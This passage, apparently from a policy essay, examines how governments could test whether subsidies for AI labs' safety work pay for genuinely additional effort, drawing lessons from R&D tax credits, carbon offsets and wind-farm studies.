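Even so, the credit seems to increase research by an estimated 8.6 to 34.3 per cent, depending on how strongly companies respond to lower costs. On the lower estimate, a company that would otherwise spend $100 million a year would spend $108.6 million and receive a credit of about $7.6 million under the 14 per cent version. Each dollar of credit would produce about $1.13 of new research, although the company would have done 92 per cent of the work anyway. On the higher estimate, each dollar would produce about $3.65.

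*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Some companies reached that share by counting administrative costs as research, and the paper estimates that such relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research spending. A minimum share of spending on safety for AI labs would be a similar threshold, and the line between safety and product work is at least as easy to blur.

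### Applying the two tests to AI developers

Officials could apply the carbon test fairly easily to the deception study, because the study costs money and brings in no sales. They would have more trouble with the fix for the bank's invented fees, because the developer could claim that the bank would have signed anyway, and only the developer and the bank would know whether that was true. Misuse classifiers would be harder still to judge. They may add nothing to sales, but a developer might install them for fear of lawsuits and leave that reason out of its application.

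The common-practice check could also mislead officials. If two leading labs already ran classifiers without a subsidy, a third lab's classifiers would look like ordinary business, even if the first two had acted out of conviction.

If a test excludes anything the law requires, companies and governments have a reason to delay new requirements. *How additional is the CDM?* describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which may lose credits if they regulate emissions. If a state paid labs under such a test to contain their agents during evaluations, a law requiring containment would end the payments, so the labs would have a reason to oppose it.

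A formula would need less guesswork but would have to account for rapid growth. Suppose a lab's safety spending rises from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8 only because its whole budget doubles every year. If the base were half the lab's average safety spending over the first three years, it would be about 1.2 units, so about 6.8 of the 8 units would qualify even though safety's share of the budget had not changed. A base that grew with the lab's total budget, as the regular research credit's base grows with sales, would largely avoid this problem, but it would give the lab even more reason to relabel product work as safety.

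### Finding a comparison among a few labs

Calel and colleagues could compare the 476 wind farms that received credits with 870 that did not. They also considered studying China but could not identify any wind farms there without the scheme's support. A subsidy available to every leading AI developer would also leave evaluators without a comparison group.

Choosing labs at random would not help much. If a government subsidised two labs out of five, there would be ten possible pairs. Even if the subsidy did nothing, there would be a one in ten chance that the chosen pair were the two labs whose safety work grew most. The labs without a subsidy would also be a poor comparison, because they could copy the subsidised labs' published methods or increase their own safety work to keep up.

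In principle, the wind-farm method can work with a single good comparison. If an unsubsidised lab paid for a defence that customers cared about only slightly, a subsidised lab would probably have paid for one they cared about a lot, even without the subsidy. This assumes both labs wanted only profit. If the unsubsidised lab was Anthropic, it might have acted out of conviction, and evaluators could learn little from its spending about what a commercial rival would do. Evaluators could add developers in other countries to the comparison, but those developers face different laws and customers.

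### Labs that acted early

The choice of base also determines how a subsidy treats labs that started early. Suppose one lab spent 100 units a year on safety for the past three years, another spent 20 a year, and both spend 100 this year. The table shows what each would receive at a rate of 14 per cent.

| Base | Lab that already spent 100 | Lab that rose from 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the lab's own past average | 7.0 | 12.6 |
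| The whole of its own past average | 0 | 11.2 |
| The average of both labs' past spending | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If a subsidy for safety research covers only spending above a lab's own past level, a lab that started early receives less for the same work, or nothing. A lab that expected such a subsidy next year would also have a reason to delay hiring safety researchers.

The shared average treats the two labs equally but pays the early one for changing nothing. According to Probst and colleagues, American forest owners benefited from a similar rule. It often compared their forests with the regional average for the same forest type, and many owners who joined had been cutting fewer trees than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing how they managed their land.

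Using a fixed year from before the subsidy would stop labs from lowering their base by waiting, but the base would soon be out of date. GAO found that relying on research spending from the 1980s was an important cause of wasted research credits. Leading AI developers have changed so quickly that even a base from 2023 would describe very different companies.

### What a mistaken payment costs

A government wastes money when it gives a research tax credit for work a company would have done anyway. Approving a carbon credit for such work also lets someone else pollute more. Calel and colleagues estimate that the unnecessary credits for Indian wind farms could add 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to global emissions.

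A cash subsidy for AI safety could therefore be worth having even if it often paid for work that would have happened anyway, as the research credit may be. A scheme that let labs earn permission for more capabilities research by doing safety work would need a much stricter test of whether that work was additional. If a lab earned one extra unit of capabilities compute for each unit of supposedly additional safety work, and 52 per cent of that work would have happened anyway, 10 extra units of capabilities compute would bring only 4.8 units of new safety work.
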